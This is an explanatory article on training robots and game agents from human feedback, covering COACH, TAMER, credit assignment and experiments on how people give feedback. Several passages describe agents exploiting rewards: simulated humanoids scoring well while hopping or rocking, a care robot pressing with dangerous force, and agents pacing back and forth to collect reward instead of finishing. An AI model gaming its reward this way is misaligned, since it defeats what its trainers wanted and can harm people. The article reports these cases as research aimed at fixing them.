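# Training robots and control agents from human feedback and critique

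## What does it mean to train an agent from human feedback?

Training an agent from human feedback means that a person judges what the agent does, and a learning algorithm uses those judgements to change how it acts. The agent may be a robot, a simulated body or a video game character. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Usually a programmer writes a formula to score the agent's behaviour, but here a person's judgements replace some or all of that formula.

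MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera, this way. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose whether to drive forward, drive backward, turn clockwise, turn counterclockwise or do nothing. The trainer watched and used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. One behaviour was hiding from a pink ball, which meant backing away when the ball was near and turning away when it was far. Anyone watching can see whether the robot is doing this, but a programmer specifying it as a formula would have to decide how many centimetres count as near and how far the robot must turn, then work out those quantities from camera images. The trainer taught five such behaviours in under two minutes each, including checking that they worked. The trainer was a co-author who knew the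 algorithm well, so a novice might need much longer.

### The basic quantities

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r* and moves to a new state *s′*. The state should contain everything that matters for the next decision. A camera image is incomplete because it doesn't show, for example, a ball behind the robot. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

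The TurtleBot's simplest task is following the ball. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the ball is to the robot's left. The robot turns left with probability 1/3 and drives straight with probability 2/3. If it turns, the ball is directly ahead, and the next move reaches it for a reward of 10. If it drives straight, it loses the ball and the run ends with a reward of 0.

The agent tries to maximise the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

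r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 now if it arrives one step later, and 8.1 if it arrives two steps later.

The action value Q is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action and then follows its policy. The state value V is the average of those action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

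Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γV(s′)]

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

With the ball dead ahead, V is 10. Turning left therefore has an action value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, driving straight on has an action value of 0, and the value of the starting state is 1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 0 = 3. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

So turning left has an advantage of 6 and driving straight on has an advantage of −3.

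The advantage changes when the policy changes. Once the robot turns left two times out of three, V rises to 6 and the advantage of turning left is only 3. Once it always turns left, the advantage is 0, although the action value is still 9. This matters a good deal when the number comes from a person, because a trainer who presses "good" may have in mind something like the action value, which stays at 9, or something like the advantage, which falls from 6 to 0 as the robot improves.

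### How the policy changes

Some algorithms learn action values and let the policy follow from them. Q-learning, the best known, estimates Q for the best possible policy and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Write θ for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. After each action the algorithm changes them by

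Δθ = α × [∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] × A(s, a)

Here ∇π is the direction to change θ to make the action just taken more likely, and α is a small learning rate. The sign of the advantage determines whether θ moves in that direction or the opposite one, and its size scales the step. Dividing by π corrects for how often the agent takes each action. Without it, an action the agent already favours would have more influence on θ simply because it comes up more often.

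Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of turning left through the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and α is 0.1. When the robot turns left, the term in brackets is 2/3 and the advantage is 6, so θ rises by 0.1 × 2/3 × 6 = 0.4 and the probability of turning left goes from 0.33 to 0.43. When it drives straight on, the term in brackets is −1/3 and the advantage is −3, so θ still rises, by 0.1, and the probability goes from 0.33 to 0.36.

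An algorithm could use Q here instead of A. The average change in θ would still be 0.2 per step, and MacGlashan and colleagues give the general rule that subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. But individual updates range from 0 to 0.6 with Q and only from 0.1 to 0.4 with A. Because the updates vary less with A, the agent needs fewer trials.

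A real robot starts out knowing neither Q nor V, and actor-critic methods deal with this by learning two things at once. The actor is the policy. The critic is a running estimate of V. After each step the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which measures how much better or worse the step went than the critic's estimate. For the left turn it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and for driving straight on it is 0 + 0 − 3 = −3. Those are exactly the advantages. When the critic is accurate, δ equals the advantage on average, so the algorithm can put δ into the policy update, and it uses the same δ to correct the critic.

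A person's judgement can enter reinforcement learning in several places. The early systems used it as the reward, *r*. COACH, the algorithm behind the TurtleBot, uses it as the advantage, so it needs no critic. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's rating and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. With preference comparisons, people choose between short clips, and a model fitted to their choices supplies the reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi et al., 2019) also describes methods that treat each press by the trainer as a label marking the action right or wrong.

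### Why not write the reward down?

A video game comes with a score, but for a robot someone has to build one from whatever the sensors or simulator can measure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example that software can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but needs some other kind of evidence to judge cleanliness. The score must also be a single number even when aims compete, as when a robot handing someone a cup should be quick but not spill. *RDA* (2026) treats this difficulty as the root of the problem.

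*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes another dilemma, the choice between a reward that is faithful to the task and one that is easy to learn from. A reward given only for finishing the task may come so rarely that the robot never finds it. Extra terms for partial progress speed up learning but can lead the robot to do something other than the task. Language models now write and revise many of these reward formulas, often better than people do, but the dilemma remains.

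The same study shows that a policy can score well and still behave badly. It used HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot with built-in rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, but the only two human raters, both authors of the study, found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

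Human judgement can also miss things that matter to a task. When the raters judged from video whether a task was complete, their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for table-top arm tasks but only 0.36 for the care tasks, where contact force matters and isn't visible on video.

The other complaint is that a hand-written reward serves only one task, so someone has to write a new one for every task a robot takes on. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods that replace hand-written rewards with a reusable evaluator built on a large pretrained model.

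### Judging and showing

If a behaviour is hard to write down, a person could demonstrate it instead. In behavioural cloning, the most direct form of learning from demonstration, the agent learns to reproduce the action that the demonstrator took in each state. Its main weakness, according to Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, is that small errors carry the agent into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to copy, and the errors compound. By contrast, a trainer who gives feedback always reacts to states the agent has reached.

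The trainer also needs less skill. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still see what went wrong. This matters for robots with bodies unlike ours, since few people could steer a many-jointed simulated walker well enough to show it how to walk.

Feedback gives an agent less information than a demonstration, which contains the right action. If the TurtleBot gets −1 for one of its five actions, it still has four others to try. MacGlashan and colleagues see the two as complementary, with demonstrations providing an initial policy and feedback tuning it afterwards.

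### Kinds of human signal

The TurtleBot's trainer rated its behavior during the run. This requires steady attention and quick reactions, and even an attentive person's feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event that prompted it. The robot takes an action every 33 milliseconds, so by then it has made 6 to 24 more decisions. Working out which decision the trainer meant is the problem of credit assignment.

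People can take their time when they mark recorded behaviour. They can pause and replay it, and can mark a single moment, a stretch or a whole attempt. But they have to spend time watching the recording, and the robot does not respond while they mark it.

Comparisons require even less of the person, who watches two clips and picks the better one without having to settle on a scale or apply it consistently from day to day. However, someone or something must choose which clips to pair, and the person's choice alone doesn't show which moment in the clip decided it.

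Correction requires the most from the person, who has to know what the robot should have done. Typically they take hold of the arm and push it onto a better path. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have treated such pushes as evidence about the reward the person has in mind, and it adds the option of moving objects in the scene instead of the robot. A correction can also be treated as a comparison in which the person prefers the corrected motion to the one the robot was making, and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) builds on this interpretation. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that when experts cannot supply a correction, they can still reject the bad step, which keeps it out of the training data.

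It also matters who starts the exchange. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates feedback that people volunteer from feedback that they give on request. Silence may be a form of agreement when people are free to speak up, but not when they answer only on request. There is some evidence that volunteered feedback is better. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment on how a robot should move around people, in which volunteered feedback matched participants' sense of safety better than feedback the system prompted. The paper also reviews 20 studies of robots that work with people. Ratings and preferences were the most common signals, at seven studies each, with two using both, and most of the experiments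 had fewer than 25 participants.

### Early systems, 2001 to 2011

The early systems treated a rating as an ordinary reward. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) described a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-only online community. Every few minutes the agent chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent, and users could reward or punish it with typed commands. Over five months it took 63,123 actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished it 3,171 times. A policy-gradient algorithm learned a separate policy for each user. Most users gave little feedback, and their policies stayed close to random. For the most active trainer, the agent chose a word game called a roll call 99 per cent of the time, in line with that person's ratings. Average reward still fell, partly because satisfied users stopped giving any. In *Online Human Training of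 a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues trained a controller that turned muscle signals into movements of a simulated arm's elbow and wrist. The trainer pressed one key for approval (+0.5) and another for disapproval (−0.5). Because a step lasted only 5 milliseconds, the algorithm let the signal from each press fade over the following steps. After less than ten minutes of training, the arm held its target angles most of the time, including on muscle signals recorded on a different day. All the signals came from one able-bodied person, so the result is only a proof of concept for amputees.

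Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people give rewards in the way such algorithms assume. Eighteen volunteers taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, using a mouse to send any value from −1 to +1 to a standard Q-learning agent. All but one succeeded. The algorithm treats each reward as a judgment of the last action, but fifteen of the eighteen rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, apparently as a hint to pick it up. Nearly 70 per cent of rewards were positive, and most players gave mainly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was mostly getting things wrong. Players also gave more feedback as they worked out how the robot learned, the opposite of what happened in LambdaMOO. Thomaz and Breazeal later redesigned the learner around these habits in work published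 up to 2008. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* gives the example of a robot that looks at the object it is about to use, so that the teacher can anticipate its next action, and reports that agents built to exploit such habits learned faster.

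## What does a person mean by "good" or "bad"?

When the TurtleBot turns towards the ball and its trainer presses +1, the number could mean at least four things.

A person's "good", recorded as +1, could be a reward. The algorithm then looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time.

"Good" or "bad" could be an estimate of the action's long-run value, Q. The trainer has then already considered where the action will lead, so the algorithm does not need to add up future rewards. TAMER treats feedback this way. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) takes the same view, comparing feedback to a noisy sample of the total future reward the trainer expects, given how the trainer thinks the agent will behave.

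The feedback could be a label that marks the turn as the right action. The size of the number then matters little, and the algorithm uses the feedback as evidence of which action the trainer wants in each state. Zhang and colleagues describe a method of this kind that allows for a trainer who sometimes presses the wrong button.

Or it could be an advantage, meaning that the turn was better than what the robot usually does. COACH relies on this reading.

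The readings differ when an action is neither the best nor the worst. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 10, 6 and 2. The middle action's value is 6 whatever the robot has been doing, and its label is always "wrong" because a better action exists. But its advantage is about +4 if the robot nearly always takes the worst action, 0 if it always takes the middle one, and about −4 if it nearly always takes the best. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts recommend feedback that changes as the advantage does, with praise for a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishment once the learner can do better.

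### The trouble with treating feedback as reward

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each correct step along a nine-step path and 0 for a step back, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁸ ≈ 8.6

An agent that steps forward, steps back and repeats this for ever collects

1 + 0 + 0.99² + 0 + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

An agent that maximises reward will therefore pace back and forth and never arrive. Making the last step worth 5 instead of 1 raises the value of the direct walk only to about 12. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent with feedback much like this on a simulated grid where the shortest safe route takes nine steps. The agent did badly because it kept avoiding the end of the trial.

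A positive reward cycle is a loop that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain. The trainer can remove this one by giving −1 for each step back, which cuts the value of pacing to about 0.5, or by rewarding only the arrival, which makes pacing worthless. If people meant their feedback as reward, they ought to do one of these, at least once they saw the agent pacing.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested how people use feedback to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden, on a three-by-three grid. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single moves on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats). Of these, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of moves whose ratings add up to more than zero. The researchers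 counted a loop through the garden only if the participant also said that a dog would prefer that mix of scolding and praise to nothing. The ratings for one six-step loop, which went most of the way along the path and back through the garden, added up to +1.20 on average.

Ho and colleagues found that cycles were about as common in physical feedback as in verbal feedback. They were testing whether people think of a biscuit as an incentive but of "good dog" as a comment. Of 80 more people, half could choose only physical responses, such as a shock or a biscuit, and half only scolding and praise. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

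The researchers then had 180 people train dogs that actually learned. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and the other two used the feedback to infer what the trainer wanted. After ten simulated days, dogs of both kinds mostly kept to the path, but only those that inferred the trainer's aim consistently went into the house. The reward-maximising dogs stayed outside, where they kept receiving praise, and their trainers did not reduce the rewards for steps along the path in response. All six algorithms learned the task when a simulated trainer rewarded only the arrival and punished mistakes. The two kinds of algorithm differed in the same way in two further versions of the experiment, one in which the dogs made no random moves and one with a child in place of the dog.

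This is strong evidence against interpreting feedback as reward, although it comes from online workers and very small grids. That interpretation worked well enough for the LambdaMOO agent and the prosthetic arm described earlier, perhaps because neither task had an end point that the agent could get more reward by avoiding.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call the same problem "positive circuits" and trace it to people's tendency to give more positive than negative reward. Whether it occurs depends on the discount factor, γ. One step from the goal, the agent can finish for a reward of 1 or turn back and pace, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²). Pacing is worth more whenever γ is above about 0.62. Setting γ to 0 removes the problem because the agent then takes whichever action has the highest immediate feedback. But this only makes sense if the trainer already accounts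 for the future when giving feedback, as the long-run value reading assumes.

Another experiment by Knox and colleagues also fits badly with the idea of feedback as an incentive. They told 27 people that they were teaching an agent to play Tetris and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording, though the agent learned from both groups. Someone who believes the agent cannot learn has no reason to offer it incentives, yet the two groups differed little in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. Knox and colleagues add that the agents may have played similarly because the learning algorithm coped with differences in the feedback.

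Reading feedback as a label of correct or incorrect does not fit everyone either. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in their first experiment by how they gave feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any move onto a path square, even one that took the dog away from the house. Most of these 16 had correctly described the goal beforehand, so they may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving "go to the house" for later.

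### The virtual-dog experiment

A reward function, a table of long-run values for the best policy and a set of right-or-wrong labels each assign a single evaluation to a given action in a given state, regardless of what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people do the same.

Their participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, they moved a slider that ran from −50 to +50. It started each time at 0, labeled "Do Nothing", and its other labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats.

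The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, beginning with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest safe route.

Each participant then watched three runs from the same starting square. The researchers had programmed the dog's moves in advance, so the feedback had no effect. In the first two runs, the dog's behavior was bad for one group of participants (the improving condition), "alright" for another (steady) and good for the rest (degrading). In the third run, it was "alright" for everyone. At the first step of that run, all participants were rating the same step from the same square, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

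| Condition | First two runs | Advantage of the rated step | Mean feedback | Median | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Positive | 9.8 | 24 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Steady | Alright | About zero | −18.3 | −23.5 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Degrading | Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The three groups differed overall (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, corrected for the number of tests, the improving group differed from the steady and degrading groups (p < 0.01 for both), but those two did not differ detectably from each other.

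People tended to praise a step if they had watched a bad dog and punish the same step if they had watched a better one. No fixed reward, value or label can produce both responses. Differences in what trainers expected the dog to do next would presumably have had the opposite effect on their estimates of long-run value. People who had just watched a bad dog would expect the rest of the walk to go worse, so they should have rated the step lower.

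The weakest result is that feedback in the improving condition was positive. A Z of 1.71 would not reach significance at the usual threshold in a two-sided test, and a mean so far below the median suggests that a fair number of people punished the improved step. The paper does not report how many people took part. The difference between the groups is better supported, and a much larger study found something similar.

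In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020), 900 people across six trials watched agents play Atari games and rated each clip from 1 to 5. Some saw a weak agent before a middling one, others saw a strong agent first, and a control group started with a middling agent. Compared with the control group, people rated the middling agent higher after seeing a weak one and lower after seeing a strong one. This happened in all three games (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout).

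Ramesh and colleagues interpret this as a bias, the contrast effect, which also appears in the marking of student essays and the judging of Olympic sports. MacGlashan and colleagues see the dependence on history as useful information for the agent. People giving feedback based on advantage compare an action with what this agent usually does, while people showing a contrast effect compare it with whatever they watched last, so a trainer who had just seen a better robot would punish an adequate one. Neither study separates the two explanations, because in each the last thing people watched was also their best guide to what the agent usually does.

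It matters which is right, because in simulations by Ramesh and colleagues, agents performed up to 98 per cent worse when their trainers underrated them because of past performance. A visible game score may help steady people's judgements. When the score was on screen in Pong, people who had watched a strong agent no longer gave significantly lower ratings (p = 0.07), but those who had watched a weak one still gave higher ratings.

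### Is feedback the same as the advantage?

The virtual-dog experiment shows that feedback depends on past behaviour. COACH rests on a stronger claim, that the advantage is a good model of the number people give. The steady condition tests this claim directly. A dog that always begins with a step to the left does exactly as well as usual when it does so again, so the advantage is zero. If the claim held, people would have left the slider where it was, but they gave −18.3 on average, a clear punishment.

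Feedback in the degrading condition also doesn't match the advantage well. The advantage there is negative, so feedback should have been lower than in the steady condition. It was slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. A right-or-wrong label fits the steady and degrading conditions better, since the detour is a mistake whether or not the dog has made it before, but it doesn't fit the improving condition.

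One explanation for all three is that people punish the dog for falling short of the task but credit it for recent improvement, and the credit outweighs the punishment in the improving condition. Another is that people judge the dog against what it should have learned by now. In the steady condition, anyone who had criticised the detour had seen the dog ignore them twice. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

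In one experiment by Ho and colleagues, people's feedback departed from the advantage in the opposite direction. The 41 participants trained a single dog whose moves the researchers had again set in advance. The dog improved for four days and then performed perfectly for seven. By then the advantage of each correct step was zero, but on the following day people still gave the correct steps on the way to the house rewards averaging about 0.43, close to the 0.5 that stood for "Good dog!". These trainers were kinder than the advantage implies, while the steady group in the other experiment was harsher, but both tended to label wrong steps as negative and right steps as positive.

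A trainer also has to guess the agent's policy from its behaviour. In a shorter version of the experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 37 people to rate the dog's ability after each day. These ratings correlated with its true ability at 0.95, but ratings of how much it had improved since the day before correlated with its true improvement at only 0.44. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, gave the second figure as 0.85. If the lower figure is right, people judge an agent's ability much more accurately than its improvement, and feedback that rewards improvement depends on the second judgement.

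People teaching real robots can badly misjudge whether the robot is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots, including several in which the robot did not learn at all. In those studies, scripted gaze and responsive movements were enough to make people think the robot was learning, and they exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to suit the robot. Conversely, a robot may update its policy at every step without the teacher noticing until the change becomes large.

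### Why feedback fades

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, as the users in LambdaMOO did. This fits the advantage reading, because the advantage of a good action shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it. But MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that trainer fatigue could explain the decline just as well.

Fatigue should reduce feedback over time whatever the agent does. It should not turn praise into punishment, but a change in the dog's history did that within three short runs. Thomaz and colleagues also found that people teaching the simulated robot Sophie gave more feedback as they went on, which fatigue does not explain.

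More direct evidence comes from a second Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues, in which the agent started choosing moves it rated as worse whenever a trainer's feedback became less frequent. Trainers of these agents gave more feedback overall. They evidently had the energy left to give it, so part of their silence must have come from having little to correct. This does not rule out fatigue, since a run of bad moves may win back a bored trainer's attention. It was also unclear whether the extra feedback made the agents play better.

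In the 41-person experiment by Ho and colleagues, rewards for correct steps fell by about 0.05 a day on a scale from −1 to +1. Participants may have been deliberately weaning the dog off rewards, or they may have been losing interest. A good test would be whether feedback recovers when a well-trained agent gets worse and the trainer has had no rest. Metz and colleagues suggest that systems should treat a person's exhaustion and knowledge as part of the context for that person's feedback.

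The reason for a trainer's silence matters less for some algorithms than for others. If an algorithm treats feedback as an advantage, silence counts as zero and leaves the policy unchanged, whether the trainer is satisfied or not paying attention. If it treats feedback as a reward or a long-run value and records silence as zero, an action that used to earn +1 appears to have become worse.

### What people do when they can choose

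In all of these experiments, people could only rate what they saw. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked for written answers instead of ratings. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. After each video, they asked how the person would help the robot learn, and they collected 204 answers in total.

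People judged the robots both against the robots' earlier performance ("the robots aim has improved a lot") and against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). This fits the idea that feedback mixes the two, though the study does not measure how much each contributes. Some people also deliberately withheld feedback to let the robot work things out or to see whether it had learned, so their silence would not have been a sign of fatigue or indifference.

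Many of the answers could not be expressed with a good-or-bad button. People wanted to tell the robot where the furniture was, give it a new sensor or make the task easier. They said this while watching a recording, and might behave differently with a live robot. But if they have only a button, some of these intentions may affect how they press it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that feedback may concern one action, a goal the agent has misunderstood or a general preference, and that an algorithm should not treat these as interchangeable.

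Zhang and colleagues note that the meaning of feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions the trainer receives. They suggest designing algorithms that work with any kind of feedback, or that infer a trainer's style and adapt to it. The other option is to train the trainer. The co-author who taught the TurtleBot deliberately gave less praise as the robot learned each behaviour, as the advantage reading requires. The volunteers who trained Ho's virtual dogs were not told to do this, and they reduced their praise by less than that reading requires.

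## How can an agent learn by predicting its trainer's judgement?

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats feedback as a rating that the agent can learn to predict. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assumed that the trainer has in mind a function, H(s, a), that assigns a numerical rating to every action in every state. The trainer couldn't write this function down, but each button press is a sample of it. The agent fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), to these samples and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Fitting a model to examples with known answers is called supervised learning.

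At every step the agent repeats a short routine:

1. It checks whether the trainer has given feedback since the last step.
2. If so, it works out the error, which is the feedback minus the rating it predicted for its last action, and adjusts the model to make that error smaller.
3. It observes the new state, predicts a rating for each action and takes the one with the highest prediction.

When there is no feedback the agent skips the second step, since the trainer may be satisfied or may not be watching.

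Suppose the TurtleBot used TAMER and the ball was to its left. Its model predicts a rating of 0.5 for driving straight and 0.2 for turning left, so the robot drives straight, and the trainer presses −1. The error is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. If each update corrects a quarter of the error, the prediction for driving straight drops to 0.125, and the robot turns left the next time the ball is there. The robot's choice depends only on which prediction is higher, so its behaviour changes even though neither prediction is close to the trainer's real ratings yet.

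Most reinforcement learning agents need some random actions to discover alternatives. Knox and Stone found that TAMER did well without them on their tasks, because a trainer who keeps punishing an unwanted action eventually lowers the feedback predicted for that action below that predicted for another. This relies on the trainer being willing to punish. If the TurtleBot got +1 for driving straight, it would keep driving straight and might never find out that the trainer would have preferred a left turn. People tend to praise too much, and *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how this bias relates to a robot's appearance.

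TAMER also has trouble when the trainer's ratings change, as they did in the virtual-dog experiment. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and they recommended a model that updates with each new rating to track the change. But these updates can make the agent's behaviour worse. If a trainer gives +1 for a good action while it is new and +0.1 once it is routine, the prediction for that action drifts down towards 0.1, and the agent switches to a worse action that earned 0.5 early on and that the trainer hasn't rated since. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, reports that TAMER tends to forget when feedback varies between similar states, and MacGlashan and colleagues saw this on the TurtleBot.

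### Why the agent does not plan ahead

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car between two steep hills must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. The programmed reward is −1 for every step until it arrives. Backing up the opposite hill therefore earns the same −1 as pushing uselessly forward, and an ordinary agent learns the difference only by reaching the top and passing that information back through many earlier steps.

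A trainer who understands that reversing builds momentum can praise the car as soon as it reverses. The praise already takes the long-run benefit into account, so TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0 and chooses actions by the predicted rating alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classes TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward, whereas COACH acts on the policy's gradient. Knox and Stone add that H is not an exact substitute for a reward function, because it already determines which action to take.

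TAMER relies on the trainer to take an action's later consequences into account, because the algorithm does not. If the trainer presses "good" only when the car reaches the top, TAMER learns that the final push is a good action but almost nothing about how to get into position for it. An agent with a discount factor near 1 could use the same feedback, because the value of reaching the top would spread back to the earlier steps. TAMER also never checks a rating against what happened afterwards, so if the trainer mistakenly praises pushing forward from the bottom, the car will keep doing it. In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) accept that the trainer has to micromanage the agent, and say that algorithms which seek long-term reward demand less of the trainer when they work but are harder to design.

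*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) measured what an agent loses by not planning ahead. It introduced a variant, VI-TAMER, that learns the same model of the trainer's ratings but treats the predicted ratings as rewards and uses a known map to plan ahead. People recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves. A far-sighted agent could avoid the water by repeating a loop of moves that yielded positive reward. To prevent this, Knox and Stone returned the robot to the start whenever it reached the water and let it continue earning reward.

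With this change, agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 all did about equally well in training. The researchers then took the agents that had learned the route and blocked it two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way round, as did one of the 14 with a discount factor of 0.9 and none of those with lower discount factors. When the robot started from each of ten cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water every time, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Some of that gap may be because the agents had visited different cells during training. The blocked route is better evidence that agents with lower discount factors had learned which way to move in each cell but little about where they were going.

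Planning has its own drawbacks. The maze was small enough for the computer to recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per move. When Knox and Stone switched to a planner that concentrates on places near the robot, as planners for larger tasks usually do, the median number of moves before the robot first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. They attribute this to praise making familiar cells look valuable while distant cells stayed at zero, so the robot stayed near the cells it knew.

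### Which action did the trainer mean?

The Tetris agent in Knox and Stone's 2009 experiments placed less than one piece per second, so they could apply each feedback press to the latest placement. The Mountain Car agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, which was too fast for that, so there TAMER assigns credit by spreading each press over recent steps, weighting each step by the probability that the trainer meant it.

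This requires an assumption about how long people take to respond. Write f(t) for the probability density of a delay of t seconds between an action and the feedback on it. If a step began at time t_s and ended at t_e, and the feedback arrived at t_f, the step's weight is

w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = t_f − t_e to t = t_f − t_s

The limits are the trainer's shortest and longest possible delays if this step was the target. Knox and Stone always set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the grounds that people can't react faster. For Mountain Car they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. A step of 0.15 seconds wholly within this window gets a weight of 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375, so each press is divided among only three or four steps.

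Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used a much wider window when they extended the method to video games. They assumed a uniform delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds, which is a window of 3.8 seconds with a density of 1/3.8. Their game ran at about 20 steps per second, so each step lasted 0.05 seconds and had a weight of

w = 0.05 / 3.8 ≈ 0.013

Each press therefore applies equally to 76 steps, whose weights add up to 1. A step that ended 0.1 seconds before the press or one from five seconds before it has a weight of zero. A step that straddles the edge of the window, from 0.23 to 0.18 seconds before the press, gets a weight of 0.03 / 3.8 ≈ 0.008 because only 0.03 seconds of it are inside the window.

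One press of "good" gives 76 steps the same label, though the trainer probably had only a few of them in mind. The agent can still learn because it gets many presses. Actions the trainer likes occur repeatedly in the seconds before praise, while irrelevant actions occur before both praise and criticism.

The shape of the delay distribution can affect how well an agent learns. Warnell and colleagues compared their uniform distribution with a gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which peaks at a short delay then tails off. Nine people trained agents on the Atari game Bowling with the uniform version and eight with the gamma version, and the uniform version did better. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The uniform distribution gives just over half its weight to that period,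 and the gamma distribution about 1 per cent. This was a small comparison on one game, and a long window would presumably do worse where trainers respond immediately. The 2021 survey says that the best choice of distribution is unclear and largely unexplored, and that many researchers settle for a uniform one. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used a gamma distribution.

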